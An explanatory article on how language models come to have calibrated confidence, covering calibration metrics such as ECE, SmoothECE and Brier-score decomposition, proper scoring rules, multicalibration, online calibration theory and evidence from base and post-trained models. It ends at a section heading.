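# How trained language models acquire calibrated confidence: repeated exposure and explicit specification

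## What calibrated confidence is and two ways a model could get it

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer. If 70 of the answers are right, the model is calibrated on those questions. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points, and anyone who relied on the 70% figure took a bigger risk than they expected. If 90 are right, it is underconfident, and its users probably spent time checking answers that were correct.

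A model could acquire calibrated confidence in two ways. It could learn it from many single cases, each either right or wrong. Or people could set it more directly, by giving the model a probability, an instruction or a threshold, or by correcting its numbers afterwards with a fixed rule. Most real systems use some of both. The distinction matters because the two methods are likely to fail differently. On new subjects, a model may not apply the habit it learned from cases, or a fixed rule may no longer fit.

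Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, write the condition for calibration as

P(ŷ = y | conf(x, ŷ) = q) = q

where x is the question, ŷ the model's answer, y the true answer and q a level of confidence. Among all the answers that carry confidence q, a share q should be right. The condition is about groups of answers. One answer is right or wrong, and no single answer can show that 70% was the wrong number for it. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

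Calibration is separate from accuracy. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) explained this to their participants using two invented people, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 100 two-option questions.

| Stated probability | Number of answers | Paul: right | Baruch: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| .6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
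| .7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| .75 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| .9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Paul and Baruch both get 72 answers right. Paul is calibrated at every confidence level, while Baruch is underconfident at .5 and overconfident at 1.0, where a fifth of his answers are wrong. A model can likewise become calibrated without learning any new facts.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that gets 70% of a set of questions right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to distrust. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends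 only on how answers are ranked by confidence, so a model that puts 52% on all its right answers and 51% on all its wrong ones discriminates perfectly even though it is badly calibrated.

### Where to read a model's confidence

There is no single number inside a model that everyone agrees to call its confidence. Researchers read it in four places.

One measure of confidence is token probability. Before writing each token (a word or word piece), a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen option's number can serve directly as confidence. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer does not score lower merely for being long. In a variant called P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether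 it is true, and the probability of the word "True" is used as its confidence.

Another measure of confidence is agreement among sampled answers. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how many answers match. If the wording varies, the researcher first groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is called the semantic confidence.

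The researcher can also ask the model how confident it is. Its stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is a number or phrase such as "85%" or "almost certain". Asking requires no access to the model's internals. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, asking adds little overhead even at every step.

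Finally, a model can show its confidence by choosing whether to answer or abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, for declining. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token-based confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would decline, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence. That figure partly reflects the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option and recommended playing safe.

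These readings can disagree within one model because they measure different things. Token probability is the probability of a particular string of text given the text before it, and it depends heavily on that earlier text. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the context in which they measured its probability. The average token score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. Some of the published disagreement over which signal is better may therefore come from teams measuring token probability in different contexts.

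Agreement among samples measures how consistent a model's answers are, whether or not they are right. A model that has absorbed a false date may give that date ten times out of ten. Agreement is still often the most informative signal available. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), it had roughly twice the resolution (a close relative of discrimination) of stated confidence, but took about ten times as much computation. Its advantage is less clear on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the signals on 50 questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, which is too few to rank them reliably. Agreement correlated with being right at only 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but stated confidence did better at choosing which answers to withhold.

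Stated confidence is generated text, and a model may have learned to write "95%" with little connection to the evidence for the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on ten-option exam questions that they answered correctly 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token probability on the same questions. Stated confidence also ranks answers less well than token probability does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numbers and 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. Stated confidence also varies between runs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared a model's ratings of the same answers in two separate runs and found a correlation of 0.63. Many of the models in these comparisons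 are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the gaps may be a different size in the newest systems.

A model abstains when its confidence falls below some threshold, so two models with identical confidence will decline at different rates if one is more cautious. Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention beyond what token probability could predict, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that both are partial measures of a richer internal state. If so, a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without the measure of confidence used.

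### Training, exposure and specification

A model usually goes through several stages of training, and each could affect its confidence.

- **Text prediction.** The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a very large body of text, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model.
- **Example answers.** Training continues in the same way on requests paired with good responses, so that the model learns to reply to a question instead of merely continuing the text.
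- **Preference training.** People, or another model standing in for them, compare answers to the same request. Training moves the model toward the kind of answer they preferred.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results, for instance by checking a sum or running a program. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Preference training often works through reinforcement learning too, with a learned score in place of the check.

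Everything after text prediction goes by the name of post-training. None of these stages needs to have calibration as its aim.

Repeated exposure means learning confidence from many single examples or outcomes, none of which states a probability. Geng and colleagues describe one such method, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". Its developers sampled several answers to each question, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict the marks. If the model gets a certain kind of question right seven times in ten, the classifier fits the marks best by outputting about 0.7 for that kind.

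Explicit specification means setting confidence by a stated probability, instruction, threshold, written principle or fixed adjustment. For example, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. They also applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fixed number (4.1 for GPT-4o) before turning them into probabilities. A request to simulate a fair die also specifies a probability, but it is the probability of each output appearing rather than of an answer being correct.

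Learning from repeated exposure also depends on explicit specification. Exposure supplies the cases, but the designer chooses the loss or reward (the score that training tries to improve), and that choice determines what the model learns from them. Suppose a model gets a type of question right 70% of the time, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the penalty is the squared distance between confidence and outcome, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training favors the honest figure. If the penalty is the plain distance, the averages are 0.42 and 0.30, so the same outcomes train the model to claim certainty. Squared distance is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. A reward that depends only on whether answers are right puts no direct pressure on the reported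 confidence. Designers also settle smaller matters. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method that trains stated confidence on whether a model's answers were correct, requires them to decide in advance whether the model will use a scale of 0 to 100 or 0 to 9.

Specification in turn depends on exposure. The value of 4.1 for GPT-4o came from fitting 1,000 questions with known answers. An instruction to abstain below 80% confidence can work as intended only if the model already has some usable measure of confidence to compare with that threshold.

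### How people learn calibration

Psychologists tried both routes on people long before language models existed. Weather forecasters are the usual example of success. They give a probability of rain and learn within a day or so whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that American forecasters could produce reliable probabilities. However, Bickel and Kim found in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* that the channel's near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90% but not below 30% or above 90%.

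Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tried to train people to be better calibrated. In one experiment, people completed 11 sessions of 200 probability assessments, with comprehensive feedback after each session. A second experiment used three sessions. People improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Because people learned so quickly, it seems more likely that they simply adjusted their numbers than that they got better at judging what they knew. A retest is consistent with this. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 questions to 15 of the 24 trained people, three months to a year later. They were still better calibrated than an untrained group. But from hard to easy questions, their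 confidence rose only 30% as much as their accuracy, compared with 37% for the untrained group. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledge that the trained group may have been better calibrated only because the test happened to be about as hard as the ones they had trained on.

Explanation alone had less effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave about half of 71 people three pages of instructions on what calibration means, including the table of Paul and Baruch. The instructions made no significant difference, and both halves were overconfident by about 10 points. Eight people who knew the research on overconfidence overcorrected in the 500-question test, getting 75% right with an average confidence of 68%.

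A more recent experiment combined feedback and instruction. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and they improved a great deal. They were underconfident on true-or-false questions about city populations, and the course made them more so. An analyst's improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught the analysts to be less confident.

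## How calibration is measured and what feedback can guarantee

Kelly and Mandel's analysts became less confident, which helped on one task and hurt on another. To distinguish this kind of shift from better judgment, researchers need to measure how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, separately from how much the forecaster knows. They also need to know what a forecaster can learn in principle from a series of right-or-wrong outcomes, which mathematicians have worked out in some detail.

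### Reliability diagrams and the choice of bins

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces it to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920. To make one, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical. Here are ten invented answers in five bins.

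| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50–.60 | .52 wrong, .58 right | .55 | .50 | .05 |
| .60–.70 | .64 right, .66 right | .65 | 1.00 | .35 |
| .70–.80 | .72 wrong, .78 right | .75 | .50 | .25 |
| .80–.90 | .84 right, .86 wrong | .85 | .50 | .35 |
| .90–1.00 | .94 right, .96 right | .95 | 1.00 | .05 |

A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points at .75 and .85 fall well below it, which means overconfidence, and the point at .65 is far above it, which means underconfidence. (Some authors swap the axes. Geng and colleagues place overconfidence above the diagonal, which is correct when confidence is on the vertical axis.)

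The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. Each bin holds a fifth of the answers, so the ECE is 0.2 × (.05 + .35 + .25 + .35 + .05) = .21. The ECE for the same ten answers depends on the choice of bins.

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| Two bins of five answers | .05 |
| Five bins, as above | .21 |
| Bins of the same width, with edges at .55, .65 and so on | .29 |
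| Every answer in its own bin | .37 |

Overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out in wide bins, while chance looks like miscalibration in narrow ones, because a bin with two answers can only be 0%, 50% or 100% right. A perfectly calibrated model with these confidence levels would have an average ECE of about .23 in the original five bins, so a result of .21 is not evidence of miscalibration. More answers would help, but the problem comes back whenever a researcher splits a larger set by subject as well as by confidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that binned ECE nevertheless remains the most popular measure in practice.

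### SmoothECE and the distance from calibration

A second fault of ECE, which more data does not fix, is that a tiny change in the forecasts can change it greatly. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common cases, one always true and one always false. A forecaster who gives both a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If the forecaster instead says 50.1% for the true case and 49.9% for the false one, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because everything at 50.1% is true and everything at 49.9% is false. Binning the forecasts first makes the result depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even, because an even number puts a bin edge at 50%, between the two forecasts.

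*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) instead proposes measuring the average amount by which the forecasts would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated forecaster. In this example the distance is only .001, because moving both forecasts to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated.

ECE is so much larger because it measures how far the forecasts would move if each were changed to the actual frequency at its level, with 50.1% becoming 100% and 49.9% becoming 0%. The distance allows the smaller change of forecasting 50% for everything, which discards what the forecaster knew. So when the distance is small, people can take the forecasts more or less at face value, but the forecaster may still know a good deal that its forecasts don't convey.

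SmoothECE approximates this distance without fixed bins. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each answer's confidence from its outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.
2. At every point on the confidence scale, average these differences over nearby answers, with weights from a bell curve centered on that point.
3. Average the absolute size of the results along the scale, with more weight where there are more answers.
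4. Adjust the width of the bell curve until the final figure equals the width.

Widening the curve never increases the figure, so exactly one width satisfies the last step and nobody has to choose it. For the ten answers above, SmoothECE is about .09.

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. These bounds are loose, since a distance of .01 is compatible with any SmoothECE from .005 to .2. Some looseness is unavoidable. Gopalan and Hu explain that confidences and outcomes alone can't distinguish a distance of .1 from one of .02, because the distance also depends on which questions received which confidence. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that even with the questions available, computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so no fast method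 is known and most computer scientists expect none.

Ordinary bins still work well when a forecaster uses only a few values, because each value can have its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran give the example of Finnish rain forecasters, who used only multiples of 10%. The same applies to a language model that states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 9.

### Proper scoring rules

ECE describes a whole set of answers, whereas training usually needs a penalty for each one. Suppose a model gives confidence c to an answer that has a true probability p of being right. The Brier score is the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so the penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

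p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the squared term is zero only when c = p. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model's stated confidence equals the true probability. An error of 10 percentage points in either direction raises the average penalty by .01.

The log score has a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected penalty is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and its slope is

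(c − p) / (c(1 − c))

The slope is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above it, so the minimum is again at c = p. Both scores are proper scoring rules, but the log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. For a wrong answer at 99% confidence, the penalty is .98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 100%, the log penalty is infinite. Training on text prediction minimizes the log score of each token, which is why a base model might become calibrated without anyone intending it.

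The derivation also explains how repeated exposure can teach a model a probability even though each example is only right or wrong. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on a type of question that it gets right 70% of the time, and each outcome moves its confidence in proportion to the gap between that confidence and the outcome, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In ten questions, seven right answers push confidence up by 0.1 each and three wrong ones push it down by 0.9 each, for totals of 0.7 up and 2.7 down, so confidence falls. At 70% confidence, the upward and downward pushes both total 2.1 and cancel, so the model's confidence settles at the frequency of right answers.

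Proper scores are also closely connected to decisions. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Carrying it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecaster is calibrated, a person who sees only the forecast can do no better than to treat it as the true probability and apply that threshold. Gopalan and Hu prove that treating calibrated forecasts this way is optimal for every decision problem, and that if the forecaster is miscalibrated, it is suboptimal for at least one.

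*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures calibration error as the most that anyone could lose by trusting the forecasts when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This maximum loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error (ECE) and twice the ECE. With an ECE of .1, it could be anywhere from .01 to .20, depending on where the errors fall.

### Separating calibration from discrimination

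The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, and the algebra above separates them. Take a group of answers that all have confidence c, of which a share a were right. Their average Brier score is

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration part. The second, which *Calibeating* (2022) calls refinement, is small when the answers in the group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The full score is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all groups and weighted by group size.

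Lichtenstein and Fischhoff invented two people, Paul and Baruch, who each got 72 of 100 questions right. This pair makes a convenient test. The last column adds a third person with the same accuracy who gives 72% as their confidence on every question.

| | Paul | Baruch | Always 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | .12 | 0 |
| Brier score | .167 | .209 | .202 |
| Calibration part | 0 | .018 | 0 |
| Refinement part | .167 | .191 | .202 |
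| AUROC | .76 | .60 | .50 |

Baruch has some idea which answers are right, but his stated probabilities are so miscalibrated that his Brier score is worse than that of the person who says 72% every time. If he replaced each stated probability with the actual share of right answers at that level, his score would improve from .209 to .191, but no such relabeling could make it as good as Paul's. A fixed correction can remove the calibration part of the score, but to improve the refinement part, a forecaster needs a new way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

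Each person's AUROC comes from pairing each of their 72 right answers with each of their 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs. With ties counted as half, Paul gave the right answer the higher confidence in 1,533 pairs (76%) and Baruch in 1,213 (60%).

AUROC and refinement can disagree. A model whose high-confidence answers are mostly wrong and whose low-confidence answers are mostly right has an AUROC below .5, but its refinement may be excellent because its confidence is informative once reversed. Either measure is a useful addition to a reliability diagram. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) compares two correction methods and finds that SmoothECE plots make it hard to choose between them, because the plots don't show sharpness, which is how informative the forecasts are.

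### Full calibration and multicalibration

Most studies of language models measure confidence calibration, which concerns only the probability of the model's top answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to semantic confidence, the share of a model's samples that agree in meaning.

Full calibration is stricter than confidence calibration because it covers every option. Suppose a model answers many three-option questions with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the correct option turns out to be the first one 60% of the time, the second 10% and the third 30%. The model has confidence calibration but not full calibration. A doctor could rely on its probability for the leading diagnosis, but one who used the 10% figure to rule out a disease would miss three times as many cases as expected. Full calibration is also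 much harder to check, because a researcher needs many questions with nearly the same set of probabilities. Błasiok and Nakkiran report that there is no consensus on how to measure calibration with more than two outcomes.

Both definitions average over all the questions in a set, so opposite errors can cancel. For example, a model might answer 100 history questions and 100 medical questions, all with 70% confidence.

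| | Confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 70% | 90 of 100 | 20 points too low |
| Medicine | 70% | 50 of 100 | 20 points too high |
| Together | 70% | 140 of 200 | none |

The ECE for the whole set is zero. But if someone later asks the model four medical questions for every history question, only 58% of its answers will be right at the same 70% confidence. The model is unchanged, but it was calibrated for a different mixture of questions. This is a simple reason why calibration may fail to carry over to a new use.

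Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within each group, up to a small tolerance. The groups can overlap and be very numerous. The motivation was fairness. A lender could predict the average repayment rate of a poorer community for every member of it. Those predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would shut out the members who were likely to repay.

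Their method learns from outcomes alone. It finds a group and a prediction level where the average prediction is off by more than the tolerance, shifts those predictions toward the observed frequency, and repeats. In the example above, it would move history to 90% and medicine to 50%. This would also make the predictions more accurate, improving the Brier score from .21 to .17. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that they can convert any predictor into a multicalibrated one that is no less accurate.

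The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of groups but steeply as the groups get smaller or the allowed error shrinks. Someone also has to specify the groups, or at least the kind of rule that can define one. Calibration within every conceivable group would require knowing the true probability of every case, which no limited sample can provide.

### What outcomes alone can guarantee

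The measures so far describe a fixed set of questions. A separate line of theory concerns a forecaster who makes predictions in sequence, learns each outcome, and can assume nothing about future outcomes. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, credit the standard definition of calibration to the statistician A. P. Dawid in 1982. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, just as a model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other probability.

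No deterministic forecasting method can guarantee calibration. Suppose an adversary controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. The adversary can work out tomorrow's forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The frequency of rain is then 100% for each forecast level below 50% and 0% for every other level, so each forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes and Dawid published results of this kind in 1985.

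Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way around the problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Their forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random. The adversary still knows the method and the whole history, but has to choose the weather without seeing the current random draw. The forecaster can then become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. The paper first appeared as a technical report in 1991, and Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected it, saying the result could not be true.

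Hart's own short proof starts with a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy, and so knows the probability of rain each day. The forecaster rounds that probability to the nearest 10% and announces it. Rounding adds an error of at most 5 percentage points and, with enough days at each forecast level, chance adds at most another 5, so the calibration error is at most 10 points.

That gives the forecaster a good reply to each strategy the adversary might use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which both players may randomize. If one player has a good enough reply to every strategy of the other, that player also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the adversary's strategy.

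Hart also calculates how long this takes. To reach a calibration error of 1/N, the forecaster needs about N levels, and each level needs about N² days for random variation to average out, so the total is about N³ days. Reaching an error of 10 percentage points takes about 1,000 days, and reaching 1 point takes about a million.

The minimax proof shows only that a suitable strategy exists. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) describes an explicit one that Foster published in 1999. The forecaster divides the probability scale into intervals and tracks how often it has rained after forecasts in each. If the rain frequency for some interval falls within that interval, the forecaster uses it again. If there is no such interval, it must have rained too often after forecasts in the lowest interval and too rarely after forecasts in the highest. Some pair of neighboring intervals must then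 have too much rain in the lower and too little in the upper. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the errors. Rain would improve the upper interval's record and worsen the lower's, and a dry day would do the reverse. Since the adversary doesn't know which interval the forecaster will pick, neither rain nor a dry day does more harm than good on average.

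How fast the error shrinks depends on how it is measured. Foster and Vohra's result implies that total ECE-type error grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T forecasts. No one improved that exponent for more than two decades, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) lowers it only from .667 to .663.

Under smoother measures, calibration error can shrink faster, and the forecaster doesn't need to randomize. The adversary who defeats deterministic forecasters relies on a measure that treats 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts, but a smooth measure pools them. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic method that keeps the total distance from calibration over T forecasts to at most 2√T + 1. For 10,000 forecasts that is 201, or about .02 per forecast. They also prove that no method can achieve growth slower than order √T against every adversary.

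A forecaster can meet these guarantees without knowing anything about the weather, so a calibrated record does not prove such knowledge. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* applies Foster's procedure to hourly rain data from Pittsburgh and warns that a forecaster can appear calibrated by predicting roughly the long-run rate of rain, while expert forecasts vary sharply from day to day. Calibration also does not determine the right probability for a single day. Gopalan and Hu point out that two forecasters can both be calibrated even if one says 60% and the other says 30% for the same day, because each one's record averages over a different set of days.

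A forecaster can improve its measured calibration by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. The honest forecast for a fair coin is always 50%, but over 10,000 flips the number of heads will typically differ from the forecast total of 5,000 by about 50. Ji and Gu describe a result by Qiao and Zheng in which a forecaster adjusts each prediction slightly to make up for past misses and ends with a far smaller smooth calibration error. Every such adjustment worsens the expected Brier score, so proper scoring rules are safer training targets than calibration error.

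Feedback on outcomes can, however, correct the calibration of a forecaster who already knows something. Hart notes that a calibrated procedure can take another forecaster's predictions as input and improve on that forecaster's Brier score by the score's entire calibration component, up to a small error. Over a long enough run of similar questions, this would improve Baruch's score from .209 to about .191. Feedback after each forecast would calibrate his probabilities, but it would not on its own give him Paul's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

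These online guarantees all depend on feedback after every forecast. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training gets no such feedback once deployed, so its calibration on new questions depends on how closely those questions resemble the ones it learned from.

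## How predicting text produces calibration

A language model gets most of its feedback from predicting text, which is repeated exposure on a very large scale. The penalty for each prediction is the log score, a proper scoring rule, so a model with the lowest possible average penalty would be calibrated. No real model reaches that minimum, so it is not obvious why a model that is ignorant about many things should still be calibrated.

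### Miscalibration as an unused improvement

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model can be calibrated without reaching the lowest possible loss, as long as no simple adjustment to its predicted probabilities would reduce the loss much.

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to a group of answers, of which 60% are right. Its average log loss on them is

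−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If it gave the same answers 60% confidence, the loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

Changing every 70% confidence to 60% achieves this reduction of about .023 per question without any new knowledge about the questions.

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that replaces each confidence level with another would reduce its average loss. This follows from the definition of a proper scoring rule, because the average loss at each confidence level is lowest when the confidence equals the share of answers that are right.

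This is a form of local loss optimality, which means that no change from a specified set would reduce the loss, even if other changes would reduce it a great deal. For example, if a model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's average accuracy, relabeling that confidence would not reduce the loss.

Real models are only roughly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. It covers rules that adjust similar confidences by similar amounts. Let G be the most that such a rule could take off the average Brier score, and let e be the smooth calibration error, a close relative of the distance from calibration. Then

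e² ≤ G ≤ 2e

If every answer has 70% confidence and 60% are right, e is .1 and G is .01, exactly the lower bound. The lower bound is the useful one here because it limits how miscalibrated a well-trained model can be. If G is at most .0001, the smooth calibration error e is at most .01. For log loss the lower bound is 2e², which is .02 in the example, and the actual gain is about .023.

### Whether training finds the easy improvements

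A model will therefore be calibrated if no relabeling of its forecasts would lower its loss. Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half the cases belong to class 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on some scale. The other half belong to class 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 100% above 1. The S-curve with the lowest log loss gives about 81% just below 1, where the true probability is 50%. A relabeling rule could fix this, but the resulting forecasts would not form a curve of the permitted shape. A flat forecast of 50% is permitted and perfectly calibrated, but it has a higher log loss.

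Deep networks are more flexible because a few extra layers can carry out a smooth relabeling. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if one more layer would noticeably reduce a leading network's loss, its developers would probably have added it. They also conjecture that in a deep enough network, relabeling takes only a simple update to the existing weights, which ordinary training would have found. They call this conjecture informal and speculative.

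They do have a proof for an idealized training method, which finds the best trade-off between a model's Brier score and its complexity. Suppose each unit of complexity carries a penalty of λ and a relabeling adds at most one unit. If a relabeling could lower the Brier score by more than λ, the method would already have included it. So relabeling can lower the score by at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) also proves, roughly, that if small networks can express a set of adjustments, then after minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks, none of those adjustments would reduce it much further. But actual training proceeds by small steps and may not find the minimum, so the assumption is plausible but unproved.

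The data a model trains on also differs from the questions people later ask it. To be calibrated on new questions, a model must have no easy way left to reduce its loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Developers trained those classifiers on small datasets until they fit the training images almost perfectly, so their loss on those images was a poor guide to their loss on new ones. Many language models train on each piece of text only once, so their loss on training text is close to their loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on text held out from training and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care mainly about the error rate and often continue training even while the loss on new images rises.

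The argument is weaker for unusual subjects, because a reduction of .023 per question affects the total loss only in proportion to how often such questions come up. If a subject makes up a millionth of the training text, fixing the model's confidence on it barely lowers the total loss. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that each set of test questions resembles a reasonably large part of the training text.

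### Early evidence from multiple-choice questions

Tests published in 2020 gave mixed results. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that the early models BERT and RoBERTa were calibrated on material similar to their training data for each task. On less familiar material, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of baseline models. However, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were often overconfident when answering questions, with many of their confidence scores close to 0 or 1.

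Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) provided clearer evidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They labeled each question's options with letters and used the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG Bench tasks. We would expect this from local loss optimality, since a model can run out of easy ways to reduce its loss on a subject it knows little about.

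The results depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 examples didn't help. On true-or-false questions, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Judging its own sampled answers was harder. Without examples in the prompt, the probability it assigned to an answer being true was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Examples made it reasonably well calibrated, but did less to help it separate right answers from wrong ones.

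OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains probably the best-known evidence. It describes the base model as highly calibrated and includes a reliability diagram for part of MMLU, in which the points lie close to the diagonal. A second diagram shows that post-training made calibration significantly worse on the same questions. The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so a general loss of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

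The answer to every lettered question was a single token, so calibrated token probabilities were enough for calibrated answers. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibration when the model wasn't shown answer options. Without options, a model can write "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", so the probability of one answer is divided among many strings.

### From tokens to meanings

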